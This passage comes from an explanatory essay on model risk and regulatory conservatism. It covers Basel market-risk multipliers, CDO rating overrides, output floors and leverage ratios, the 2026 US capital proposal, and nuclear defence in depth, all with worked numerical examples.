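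- at least 24 real prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period
- at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months

The table applies the test at the end of December to four bonds.

| When the bond traded | Days with a real price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 104 | Pass |
| Once every two weeks | 26 | Pass |
| On 30 days, all in March and April | 30 | Fail |
| Every working day from January to May, then never | About 105 | Pass |

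The last bond passes even though nobody has traded it for seven months, because the second option doesn't limit the gaps between prices. The test also doesn't require any of the prices to come from a crisis. It can show that a bank has too little data, but passing it is weak evidence that the data are good enough.

If a risk factor fails, the bank must cover it with a stress scenario. Under the EU's *Article 325bk Calculation of stress scenario risk measure* (2019), the charge is the loss the bank would suffer from an extreme future shock to that factor, and the bank's supervisor must accept the scenario. The consultancy Management Solutions (2019) notes that the scenario must be at least as prudent as expected shortfall, the measure used for modelled risks, which is the average loss beyond the VaR cutoff. The European Commission explains that a bank can calculate the shock directly from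 past prices only if it has enough of them. Otherwise it must use another method, so expert and regulatory judgment matters most for the factors with the least data.

Some risks are missing from the model altogether. *Internal model approach* (2023), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes an extra capital charge for these "risks not in model". A US proposal of March 2026 addresses simplified models. It would compare the profits and losses implied by each trading desk's risk model with those from the model the bank uses for its accounts. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a bank with a moderate mismatch would lose part of the capital saving it gets from using its own model. The test would have no automatic consequences for the first three years.

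A separate charge gives the bank a reason to gather better data without changing the rest of the model. But in a crisis, trading in some bonds may dry up and more risk factors may then fail the test, which would raise capital requirements when banks find it hardest to raise capital.

### The multiplier of three

Under the Basel Committee's rules, banks multiplied their ten-day 99% VaR by three. The reasons first given for this multiplier were mostly practical. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* mentions banks' stress tests and their trading results, which suggested that three was enough. Critics saw the number as a political compromise. Stahl justified it mathematically in a 1997 paper in *Risk* magazine.

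Let X be a portfolio's gain or loss over the period. Suppose its average is zero and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread, is σ. Chebyshev's inequality applies to any distribution with a finite standard deviation:

P(|X| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

If the distribution is symmetric, large losses are as likely as large gains, so losses account for half of this probability:

P(loss ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(2k²)

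For a 99% VaR, setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives k² = 50 and k ≈ 7.07, so the 99% loss is at most 7.07σ for any symmetric distribution. A bank that assumes a normal distribution puts the loss at 2.33σ, about a third of that bound. Multiplying the bank's estimate by three therefore covers the error from assuming the wrong shape, as long as its σ is right and the true distribution is symmetric.

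The answer depends on the assumptions, though. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) gives a limit for distributions with a single peak, a reasonable assumption for most share returns. The table compares this limit with three other cases.

| What the bank knows about the shape | Largest possible 99% loss | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
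| Nothing | 9.95σ | 4.28 |
| It is symmetric | 7.07σ | 3.04 |
| It has a single peak | 6.59σ | 2.83 |
| It is symmetric and has a single peak | 4.71σ | 2.03 |

Mercadier and Strobel suggest that a multiplier between two and three could be enough. They tested the single-peak limit on daily share returns from 1,748 companies in 44 countries. In more than ten million comparisons for each of two time windows, the observed 99% loss never exceeded the limit. But they calculated both the loss and σ from the same past days, so they didn't test whether the limit holds when volatility later jumps.

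A wrong σ is at least as dangerous as a wrong shape. JPMorgan's flawed 2012 model had probably halved its estimate of volatility. If the estimate of σ is half the true value, three times the bank's VaR is only 1.5 times the correct figure for a normal curve, and covering the worst symmetric distribution would take a multiplier of six. The factor of three does allow for unnoticed rises in volatility, as Stahl also argued, but it can't fully cover errors in both σ and shape at once.

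### The cost of a fixed margin

Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, replied that Stahl's argument assumes far too much ignorance. Analysts know that extreme market losses are more common than a normal curve predicts, and that their frequency follows a fairly regular pattern:

P(loss > r) ≈ a × r^(−α)

Here a sets the scale, and a smaller α means more extreme losses. Danielsson and colleagues proposed using past returns for ordinary losses and this formula for rare ones. They tested their method on 500 random portfolios of seven US shares over 1,000 days and counted how often losses exceeded VaR.

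| Method | Days beyond 99% VaR | Days beyond 99.95% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a correct model | 10 | 0.5 |
| Normal curve | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| Past returns only | 7.7 | 0 |
| Past returns plus the formula | 8.2 | 0.6 |

The normal curve did badly with rare losses, while the new method stayed close to the target. But the Basel rules would still have required a bank using the new method to multiply its risk estimate by three.

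Danielsson and colleagues objected mainly to the incentives. The rules raised the multiplier from three to as much as four if a bank's model did badly in backtesting. Suppose a portfolio's correct VaR is $10 million. A bank with an accurate model holds $30 million. A bank whose model reports $6 million holds only $24 million, even with the maximum multiplier. Losses would exceed the second bank's daily VaR on about 20 days a year instead of two or three, so its supervisor should withdraw the model. But the penalty alone wouldn't deter the bank. Danielsson and colleagues recommended a lower fixed multiplier and a larger maximum penalty. If the multiplier ran from two to five, the accurate bank would hold $20 million and the other $30 million.

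They also found that the shortcut for calculating ten-day VaR can overstate extreme losses. Banks could multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of 10, or 3.16. For extreme losses that follow the formula above, the correct factor is closer to 10^(1/α), which is 1.78 if α is 4. In that case, the shortcut overstates the ten-day loss by 78%, even before the multiplier is applied.

The incentive argument is the stronger part of their case. Danielsson and Zhou later found that banks can easily understate VaR on purpose without breaking any rules, and a larger fixed multiplier doesn't change that. The case for a lower multiplier is weaker because the share portfolios came from 1993 to 1996, a period without a market crash, and a model fitted to calm years can misjudge both a and α. In 2009 the Basel Committee increased the requirement instead, adding a second charge based on VaR from a year of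 severe financial stress, with its own multiplier of at least three. This deals with a wrong σ more directly than a bigger multiplier on the original VaR would.

### When caution misleads

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC warns that choosing an extreme point on a distribution isn't cautious if the distribution is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 loans with a 5% chance of default, planning for 13 defaults looks very safe if defaults are independent, because more than 13 loans will default in fewer than 1 year in 1,000. With crisis years, more than 13 will default in about 1 year in 10. Adding the crisis years would help much more than choosing a more extreme point on the wrong distribution.

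In a complex model, it may not be obvious which adjustments are cautious. For example, adding crisis years to the loan pool makes the senior tranche look riskier but can make a junior tranche look safer, so the same change can be cautious for one investor and optimistic for another.

A conservative assumption can also stop being conservative when a portfolio changes. A bank that owns long-dated bonds is being conservative when it assumes that interest rates will rise, because a rise would reduce the bonds' value. If the bank then sells the bonds and takes positions that gain from higher rates, the same assumption makes the model understate potential losses, even though the model itself has not changed.

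A margin may also give a bank an excuse not to fix a poor model. Suppose the repair would cost $2 million, while the extra capital required by the margin costs the bank $100,000 a year. The bank could put off the repair for twenty years before the margin cost more. A supervisor can make the delay more expensive by increasing the margin every year until the bank fixes the model.

The last danger is that people stop believing the numbers. *Columbia*'s engineers discounted a damage estimate partly because they thought the tool that produced it was conservative. If a flood office always adds 50% to its forecasts, local officials will learn to take a third off. They may then do the same to a forecast that has no margin in it.

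The two agencies wanted banks to measure how much caution they added, and the model's users needed that measurement too. A user learns very little from the word "conservative" but can work with a statement such as "We added 0.4 points to a best estimate of 1.8%, and actual defaults exceeded the total in 2 of the past 20 years." The 2026 guidance leaves out all of these warnings, which is a loss now that it names overlays as a response to failing models.

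### How a rating agency adjusted its model

Overrides based on judgment can make a bad estimate worse when the people making them benefit from a particular answer. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it gave to 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The model calculated how much of each CDO's debt could be rated AAA, and the agency could then approve a different amount.

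It approved more than the model allowed in 84% of cases. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. They were largest where the model was least favourable:

| CDOs, grouped by the model's result | AAA share from the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

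An upward adjustment can be justified if the model is too strict, for example because it ignores insurance or a manager's experience that the analysts know about. Griffin and Tang tested these explanations and found that they didn't account for the adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more. If the analysts had been correcting a model that was too strict, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

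The agency also departed from its own standard for default risk. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA debt met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded that, with both departures counted, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 version estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for all 916 CDOs.

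Competition may explain some of this. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, which Griffin and Tang wrote with Jordan Nickerson, found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one, so a second rating gave investors no extra protection.

### Should overrides go only one way?

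The simplest response is to let reviewers make an estimate more cautious but never less. This rule would have blocked most of the agency's adjustments. It is easy to enforce because anyone can compare the figures before and after an adjustment. It also suits organisations where the pressure is nearly always towards less cautious estimates, as the ECB's review of internal models suggests it was at European banks.

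A strict one-way rule, which lets reviewers raise the model's risk estimate but never lower it, biases the result upward. Suppose a model and four reviewers independently estimate the same risk, and each is right on average but typically off by 20%. The final figure is the highest of the five estimates, which will be about 23% too high on average. Adding reviewers increases the bias, even if they are all competent and unbiased.

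That may be acceptable for a single capital requirement, but it causes problems when an oversight body compares risks. If two bridges are equally dangerous and a nervous reviewer doubles the estimate for one, inspectors will spend too much time on that bridge and too little on the other. Developers may also submit lower estimates because they expect reviewers to raise them. The rule also doesn't prevent changes earlier in the process. JPMorgan's traders had a new model that produced a lower VaR, so they didn't need to override it.

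The EBA's two steps are a better design. Corrections based on evidence can raise or lower the estimate, and only the margin for remaining doubt must raise it. An oversight body can also make estimates harder to lower than to raise. A reviewer could raise one immediately, but lowering one would require written evidence and approval from someone with no stake in the result. The same requirements should apply to a new model that lowers the estimate. Later, the body should compare both increases and decreases with actual outcomes, where there are enough of them.

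A one-way rule also assumes that the safer direction is clear. A higher VaR in a crisis makes each bank more careful, but it may also lead many banks to sell the same assets at once. Danielsson argues in a separate paper that using VaR in regulation can increase risk at individual banks and across the financial system.

### A form for recording an override

A short form can prevent many of these problems. Suppose an aviation regulator's risk model puts the chance of a fatal cabin door failure on a fleet of regional jets at 1 in 10 million per flight. Inspectors then find corrosion on some door latches, and the model's tests didn't include corroded latches. The table shows a poor and a usable way to record the override.

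| Entry | Poor version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Model uncertainty | The tests used only clean latches, and inspectors found corrosion on 2 of 40 |
| Direction | More conservative | Raises the estimated risk of a door failure |
| Size | Ten times, to be safe | Engineers see a 30% chance that corrosion makes failure ten times as likely |
| Evidence | Expert judgment | Inspection records and a load test of one corroded latch |
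| Owner | Safety committee | A named chief engineer |
| Expiry | Until further notice | 30 days, or sooner if tests of ten more latches are complete |

An override's expiry date should force a decision without removing protection by accident. If the engineer does nothing for 30 days, the override should stay in place and go to the regulator's board, which must renew, change or end it.

Grounding the jets as a precaution could itself cause deaths, because some passengers would drive instead. Over the next three months, the jets would make 40,000 flights with 50 passengers each, or 2 million passenger trips. If a fifth of the passengers each drove 250 miles alone instead, they would add 100 million miles of driving. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1.1 people would die on the roads.

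| Assumed chance of a fatal door failure | Expected deaths if the jets fly | Expected road deaths if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Ten times the model's estimate | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 30% chance that it is ten times higher | 0.74 | 1.1 |

Grounding the jets appears to save lives if the regulator writes down "ten times, to be safe" and treats it as a fact, but under the engineers' actual view, grounding them causes more deaths on average than it prevents. The form's entry for direction should therefore also include any harm that acting on the override would increase, which here is deaths on the road.

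The regulator might still have reasons to ground the jets, such as a special duty to airline passengers, but it should state them openly instead of hiding them in the failure rate. It should also look for an action that reduces one risk without adding much to the other, such as inspecting every latch overnight and replacing the corroded ones. Without such an action, grounding would be expected to save lives on balance only if the engineers' estimate of the chance that corrosion raised the risk tenfold were above 50%. Testing ten more latches could move that estimate well above or below 50% before the 30 days are up.

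## Setting limits that hold whatever the model says

A margin added to a model's estimate usually moves with the estimate. If a bank must hold capital equal to three times its VaR and a new model halves the VaR, the requirement halves too. Bank regulators therefore also use limits that don't change when the model does. They can set a minimum for the model's result, set a limit that doesn't depend on estimated risk, or ban the model.

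### One bank under each limit

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of loans, securities and other exposures. Its internal models give risk-weighted assets of $55 billion, while the standardised approach gives $100 billion. The bank must hold Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets.

| Rule | Calculation | Tier 1 capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models alone | 6% × $55bn | $3.3bn |
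| Output floor | 6% × 72.5% × $100bn | $4.35bn |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × $200bn | $6.0bn |
| Ban on the models | 6% × $100bn | $6.0bn |

The Basel Committee's 2017 rules let a bank use its models but set an output floor, so its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the standardised total. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of all exposures, so $1 billion of government bonds counts the same as $1 billion of loans to restaurants.

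A bank has to meet whichever requirement is highest. For this bank, the leverage ratio requirement is the highest, so the floor makes no difference. The leverage ratio requirement exceeds a 6% risk-based requirement whenever the average risk weight is below 50%, and this bank's models give an average of 27.5%.

Now suppose a coding error halves the models' total to $27.5 billion. The first row of the table then falls to $1.65 billion, and the other three rows stay the same.

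The limits can still fail in other ways. The floor depends on the regulator's weights. If the regulator gives a country's bonds a weight of zero, 72.5% of that weight is still zero, so the floor offers no protection if the country defaults. The leverage ratio doesn't use risk weights, but it still depends on accounting. *Courting Crisis* (Kress et al., 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank classified billions of dollars of bonds as "held to maturity", which kept their losses out of its reported capital. A ban discards all the information in the model's output, including any warning that a particular loan book was riskier than the standard weights implied.

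### Evidence that banks bent their models

The case for these limits depends partly on whether banks' models were merely uncertain or were biased in the banks' favour. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using German loan records. When Germany allowed internal models for credit risk in 2007, banks moved their loan portfolios to them in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under standard risk weights.

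Loans under the models defaulted at rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. They also defaulted more often than loans under the standard weights, although they carried lower risk weights. The banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew about the risk that the capital calculation left out. Even a small understatement of default risk can lower the risk weight substantially. Under the Basel formula of the time, cutting the estimated chance of default on a typical business loan from 1.5% to 1% lowered its risk weight from about 106% to 92%.

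A financial crisis followed soon after the German reform and may have caused some of the extra defaults. Plosser and Santos (2014) avoided this problem in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* by studying syndicated loans, in which several US banks lend jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the same borrower's chance of default, so the borrower's actual risk can't explain any disagreement. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach a percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to dispute.

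Unlike this design, the German one includes the defaults, so it can show which bank was right. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that some banks deliberately understated risk, and that the banks with the least capital did so most.

The Basel Committee's own comparisons give a milder picture. In 2013 it published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. For the most extreme banks, differences in modelling could move a 10% capital ratio by about 2 percentage points in either direction, but most banks were within 1 point. The Committee also looked at more than 100 banks' actual books and attributed up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in their assets. Results from trading models varied more. When about 15 banks calculated the capital for the same portfolio, their answers ranged from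 roughly €13 million to €34 million, though some of that spread came from supervisors' extra multipliers.

If most of the variation in credit-risk weights reflects real risk, banning the models would throw away useful information. A floor seems better because it leaves most banks' estimates alone and overrides unusually low ones, although it can't correct the estimates of a bank that understates its risk by 20%.

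### The end of operational-risk modelling

For operational risk, regulators went further and gave up on internal models. Operational risk covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and mistakes. Under the Basel rules of 2004, a bank with permission could use its own model to work out how much capital it needed to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 1,000 years. The bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. Five years of data have about a 0.5% chance of including such a year.

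The models therefore had to extrapolate. Suppose a bank suffers a loss above $10 million about once a year, and that larger losses become rarer according to the kind of formula that fits extreme market losses:

losses per year above x = ($10m / x)^α

Setting the left side to 1/1,000 gives the loss that the bank should exceed once in 1,000 years:

x = $10m × 1,000^(1/α)

| α | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
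|---|---|
| 2 | $316 million |
| 1.5 | $1 billion |
| 1.2 | $3.2 billion |

Five years would give the bank about five losses to estimate α from. If its best estimate is 1.5, the typical error is about 0.67, which is too large to distinguish between these three rows, and the capital requirement could differ by a factor of ten. Banks added other banks' losses and their own staff's guesses about disasters, but the capital requirement then depended on which losses and guesses they chose.

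In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models because they were so complex and so different from one another that people had lost confidence in the results. The 2017 rules replaced them with a formula based mainly on a bank's income and, unless the national regulator opts out, its past losses.

The formula is easier to check but not necessarily accurate. A bank that doubles its fee income by selling a harmless product looks riskier, and one with weak fraud controls may look the same as a careful competitor. FDIC chairman Travis Hill, quoted in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, has "some skepticism that regulators can accurately measure operational risk" with a complex standard formula and asked for views on a simpler one.

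Banning a model is conservative only if its replacement is conservative too, and banks' models do not always give the lower number. The law firm Debevoise (2026) reproduces the US agencies' estimates for the country's nine largest banking groups. The groups' operational-risk models produce $1,745 billion of risk-weighted assets, while the agencies' proposed formula would produce $927 billion. The models' higher figure seldom determines how much capital the groups hold, because they must also meet a standardised requirement that is usually stricter.

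### The dispute over simple limits

Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simple limits in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long and the third was 616. Haldane argued that the added detail had made the rules less effective, because a complex rule requires more estimates, each with its own error. In a sample of about 100 large banks, the simple leverage ratio before the 2008 crisis helped distinguish banks that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not.

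The same thing happens in investing. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, calculated that an investor choosing among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before a standard optimising model reliably beat an equal split.

Aikman and colleagues (2014) tested the argument more fully in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper. In simulations, simple ways of setting capital could beat complex ones when records were short or extreme losses were common. Among 116 large banks, simple measures were often better than complex ones at identifying the banks that failed. The paper's rules of thumb, which consist of a few yes-or-no questions about matters such as leverage and short-term borrowing, did about as well as statistical models that used more information.

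These results come mostly from one crisis. In 2006 many of the banks, especially in Europe, faced no leverage limit, and their leverage ratios were informative partly because nobody was managing them to meet a rule. Once a ratio becomes a requirement, banks arrange their business around it, as they did with risk weights, so it may become less informative. More data from the same crisis wouldn't fix this weakness.

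The main objection is that a flat limit rewards riskier assets. The leverage ratio already sets the invented bank's capital requirement, so another $1 billion of exposure requires $30 million of capital, whatever the asset. If $1 billion of government bonds earns $1 million a year after funding costs and the same amount of risky business loans earns $15 million, the loans look far more attractive. The bank could replace $20 billion of zero-weight bonds with loans weighted at 100%, and its requirement would stay at $6 billion. Under a ban on models, the same swap would raise the requirement by $1.2 billion. With models allowed, the output floor would raise the requirement only after the bank had replaced about $38 billion of bonds.

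Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2020), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that US banks subject to a new leverage rule moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities compared with other banks, starting almost as soon as regulators finalised the rule in 2014. But the extra capital such a rule requires may outweigh the added risk. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimated that a leverage requirement would lead highly leveraged EU banks to take somewhat more risk but still make them much less likely to get into distress.

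US regulators recently acted on the objection. In 2014 they set the leverage requirement for the eight largest US banking groups at 5% of total exposure. A rule issued in late 2025 cut this to an average of 3.9%, by Kress's calculation. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, opposed the change because it reduced the capital required at those groups' bank subsidiaries by $219 billion and weakened the ratio as a backstop. The Federal Reserve maintains that the change restores the ratio as a backstop.

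The agencies' figures provide some evidence for the supporters' argument. Across the nine largest groups, the old leverage requirement came to 99% of the risk-based one, so for some of them it was probably the main constraint rather than a backstop. The change lowered that figure to 77%. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, reports the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman as saying that banks are using the extra room to hold more Treasury bonds, as the objection would predict. However, Kress and co-authors point out that the agencies justified the cut by saying risk-based requirements would still bind, then proposed to loosen those as well.

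The two kinds of limit work better together than alone. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann et al., 2021) applied different rules to global banks' accounts from 2005 and 2006. Combining a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding raised fewer false alarms than using any one of them to catch the same high share of banks that later failed, and each threshold could be less strict. If a bank takes on many risky assets to get around the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio will constrain it.

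### The US proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, the three US banking agencies proposed removing most internal models from the capital rules for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarises the plan, and the law firm Simpson Thacher adds detail on derivatives.

| Risk | Current rule for the largest banks | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
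| Borrowers defaulting | Calculate with models and with standard weights, and meet the stricter result | Standard weights only |
| Operational losses | Models | Formula based on business volume |
| Trading partners defaulting on derivatives | Models allowed with approval | Standard formula |
| Market prices | Models for the whole bank | Models only for trading desks that win approval, and a standard method for the rest |

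The proposal also drops the output floor. US regulators had fought hard to get the floor into the 2017 agreement, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, from the trade publication Risk.net. An earlier US proposal, in 2023, included it.

With most of the models gone, though, the floor would have little effect. The agencies estimate that market risk would account for $546 billion of the nine groups' $7.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Even if the trading models put market risk at zero, the total would fall by only about 7%, and the Basel floor takes effect only when models have cut it by 27.5%. The loss of the floor therefore matters mainly as a precedent for countries that still allow credit-risk models. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) gave this precedent as one of his reasons for voting against the plan.

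Barr's other complaint about the floor is more serious for US banks. The proposal turns the standardised result into a cap on market-risk capital. This table compares the cap with a 72.5% floor applied to market risk alone, for a bank whose standardised requirement is $100 million.

| Requirement from the bank's model | With a 72.5% floor | With the proposed cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | $72.5m | $50m |
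| $90m | $90m | $90m |
| $130m | $130m | $100m |

Under the cap, the bank holds capital equal to the lower of two estimates. If both are right on average, independent, and typically off by 20%, the lower one will be about 11% too low on average. Taking the higher one, as the largest banks now do for their total requirement, gives a figure about 11% too high on average. One defence of the cap is that the agencies set the standardised weights for market risk conservatively, so the two estimates aren't equally likely to be too low. But when a bank's own model gives a higher figure than a deliberately cautious formula, supervisors should find out why before letting the bank ignore the model.

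Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, replied that the proposal departs most from the Basel rules by removing credit-risk models, and that this makes US requirements higher than those of foreign competitors. Bowman and Barr use different baselines. For credit risk, the nine groups' models give $4.9 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the current standard weights give $7.2 trillion, and the new weights would give $6.2 trillion. The proposal is therefore stricter than the models, which foreign banks may still use, and looser than the standard weights that usually bind US banks today.

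The ban on credit-risk models also has a gap. Debevoise explains that a loan to a company would get a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own rating system classed the company as investment grade. On $10 billion of such loans, the lower weight would reduce required capital by $210 million at a 6% requirement. The bank would have to use the same ratings in its business decisions and have them independently validated every year. Supervisors could also compare the grades that different banks give the same company, as Plosser and Santos did.

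Together, the plan, a related change to the extra capital charge on the largest banks, and the stress-test reform would lower the nine groups' requirement for their highest-quality capital by 4.8%, from about $860 billion to $818 billion. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), a staff member says that lower requirements could make bank failures and systemic crises more likely "by an immaterial amount", and that capital would stay within the range researchers consider optimal. Kress and co-authors object that this range is very wide, with some estimates as high as 31% of risk-weighted assets, compared with the 12.9% they expect. They add that the agencies assume banks won't change their behaviour, although the largest US banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

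The proposal is not yet law, though comments closed on 18 June. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Bowman testified on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date. The agencies didn't propose a starting date either, so the largest banks still calculate their requirements both ways.

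### The EU and UK timetables

The EU and the UK are keeping credit-risk models and phasing in the floor. The EU started in January 2025. The UK postponed its start to January 2027, when its floor will match the EU's level for that year. The last column shows how the floor affects the invented bank, leaving out the leverage ratio.

| Year | EU floor | UK floor | Tier 1 capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
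| 2025 | 50% | None | $3.3bn |
| 2026 | 55% | None | $3.3bn |
| 2027 | 60% | 60% | $3.6bn |
| 2028 | 65% | 65% | $3.9bn |
| 2029 | 70% | 70% | $4.2bn |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | $4.35bn |

The floor does not affect this bank until 2027, because its models already give 55% of the standardised total. The slow start gives banks time to raise capital, but it also gives those with the most aggressive models almost five years to argue for softening the rule.

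The EU has already softened the floor for some corporate loans. Until the end of 2032, a loan to a company without a credit rating can count at 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation if the bank's own model estimates the company's chance of default at 0.5% or less. The floor for those loans therefore depends partly on the model it is supposed to constrain.

Trading rules are less settled. The EU has twice postponed its new market-risk requirements, most recently to January 2027, and the UK has delayed its new rules for trading models until 2028. Both did so partly to see what the US would do. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the US decision to drop the floor for trading businesses had already led to calls for similar treatment in Europe.

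### Defence in depth

Nuclear regulators had to set safety requirements before anyone could estimate the chance of a meltdown with much confidence. They adopted defence in depth, which puts several independent layers of protection between the fuel and the public and requires each one even if the others are expected to work. The fuel is a ceramic that traps most radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes surround the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the tubes and the cooling water, and in most designs a thick containment building encloses all of it. Emergency plans are a further layer outside the building.

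US rules also specify what some layers must withstand. The emergency cooling system must keep the fuel tubes below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) even if the largest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks completely. An operator can't avoid this requirement by calculating that such a break is extremely unlikely.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 tested the approach. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel then burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. The building could withstand about 60 because its designers had sized it for the steam from a large broken pipe. It kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside, whereas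 the reactor at Chernobyl had no such building when it failed in 1986.

Critics of fixed limits can also cite Three Mile Island. The rules had concentrated engineers' attention on large pipe breaks, although a major US risk study had found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger of a meltdown. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error. A leverage ratio can similarly steer a bank towards riskier assets. This is a good reason to build a risk model as well as setting fixed limits. But the containment building helped even though its designers had planned for a different accident, because it holds in steam and gas whatever has caused them. The best fixed limits also work regardless of the cause of a failure. Bank capital absorbs a loss from any source, and a bank that caps its AI payment agent at $1 million a day limits each day's losses without needing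 to know why the agent might fail.

Layers give this protection only if one event can't remove several of them at once, as the flood at Fukushima did.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses risk models alongside the fixed requirements. Under guidance it first issued in 1998, an operator can use a risk model to support a change to its plant. Even if the calculated increase in risk is small, the operator must also show that the change preserves defence in depth and adequate safety margins.

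Adding a new layer is harder. After Fukushima, the commission's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents on reactors similar in design to Fukushima's, so that operators could relieve pressure in a damaged reactor while releasing less radioactive material. The risk models put the chance of a meltdown so low that the calculated benefits didn't cover the cost, and the staff relied partly on defence in depth to justify the filters. In 2013 the commissioners required stronger vents but not the filters, and two years later they dropped the filtering rule.

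## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a model

Fixed limits reduce the damage a wrong model can do, but an oversight body still has to decide whether anyone may use the model. It can approve the model, approve it with limits, delay the decision or refuse. Before approving a model, it should write down what would make it withdraw approval, because once the model is in use, the people who depend on it have a reason to explain away warning signs.

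### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the intended use | The exact version, the approved use and range of inputs, an expiry date, the alarms and the fallback |
| Approve with limits | The model has a fault that developers can repair, and mistakes in the meantime would be small or reversible | All of the above, plus a cap on use, a deadline for each repair, and what happens if the deadline passes |
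| Delay | Evidence that someone can soon obtain would settle the question | The missing evidence, who will supply it and when, and what people will use until then |
| Refuse | Developers can't repair the fault within the model's design | The reasons, and what a new application would have to show |

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to reject a model if its faults were too severe to fix within its framework. Banks could use a model with significant but fixable faults only "under very tight constraints", if at all. Staff who control model risk could grant temporary exceptions to validation, subject to deadlines and limits on use. The agencies also suggested that banks record in their model inventories how long each model should remain valid, which can serve as the approval's expiry date.

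An approval with limits should lapse automatically when its deadline passes. Otherwise it becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. US agencies must similarly stop using non-compliant AI after a deadline, but some kept such systems running past it.

Delaying or refusing approval can also cause harm, because people will keep using their existing method, which has its own failure rate. The oversight body therefore needs a way to compare the risk of approving the model with the risk of keeping the existing method.

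### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers call a risk reduced this far "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs slightly more than it saves may therefore still be compulsory.

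Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied this test to complex models in safety-critical work. They define model risk as the expected cost of using a model, including its mistakes, and compare it with the cost of the alternatives. Their example is software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. An inspector charges £350 per image and is assumed, for simplicity, never to make a mistake. In the hybrid method, the inspector checks only the images in which the software reports a crack or a lack of penetration (a weld that doesn't go all the way through the joint).

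| True state of the weld | Inspector | Software alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous (contains gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

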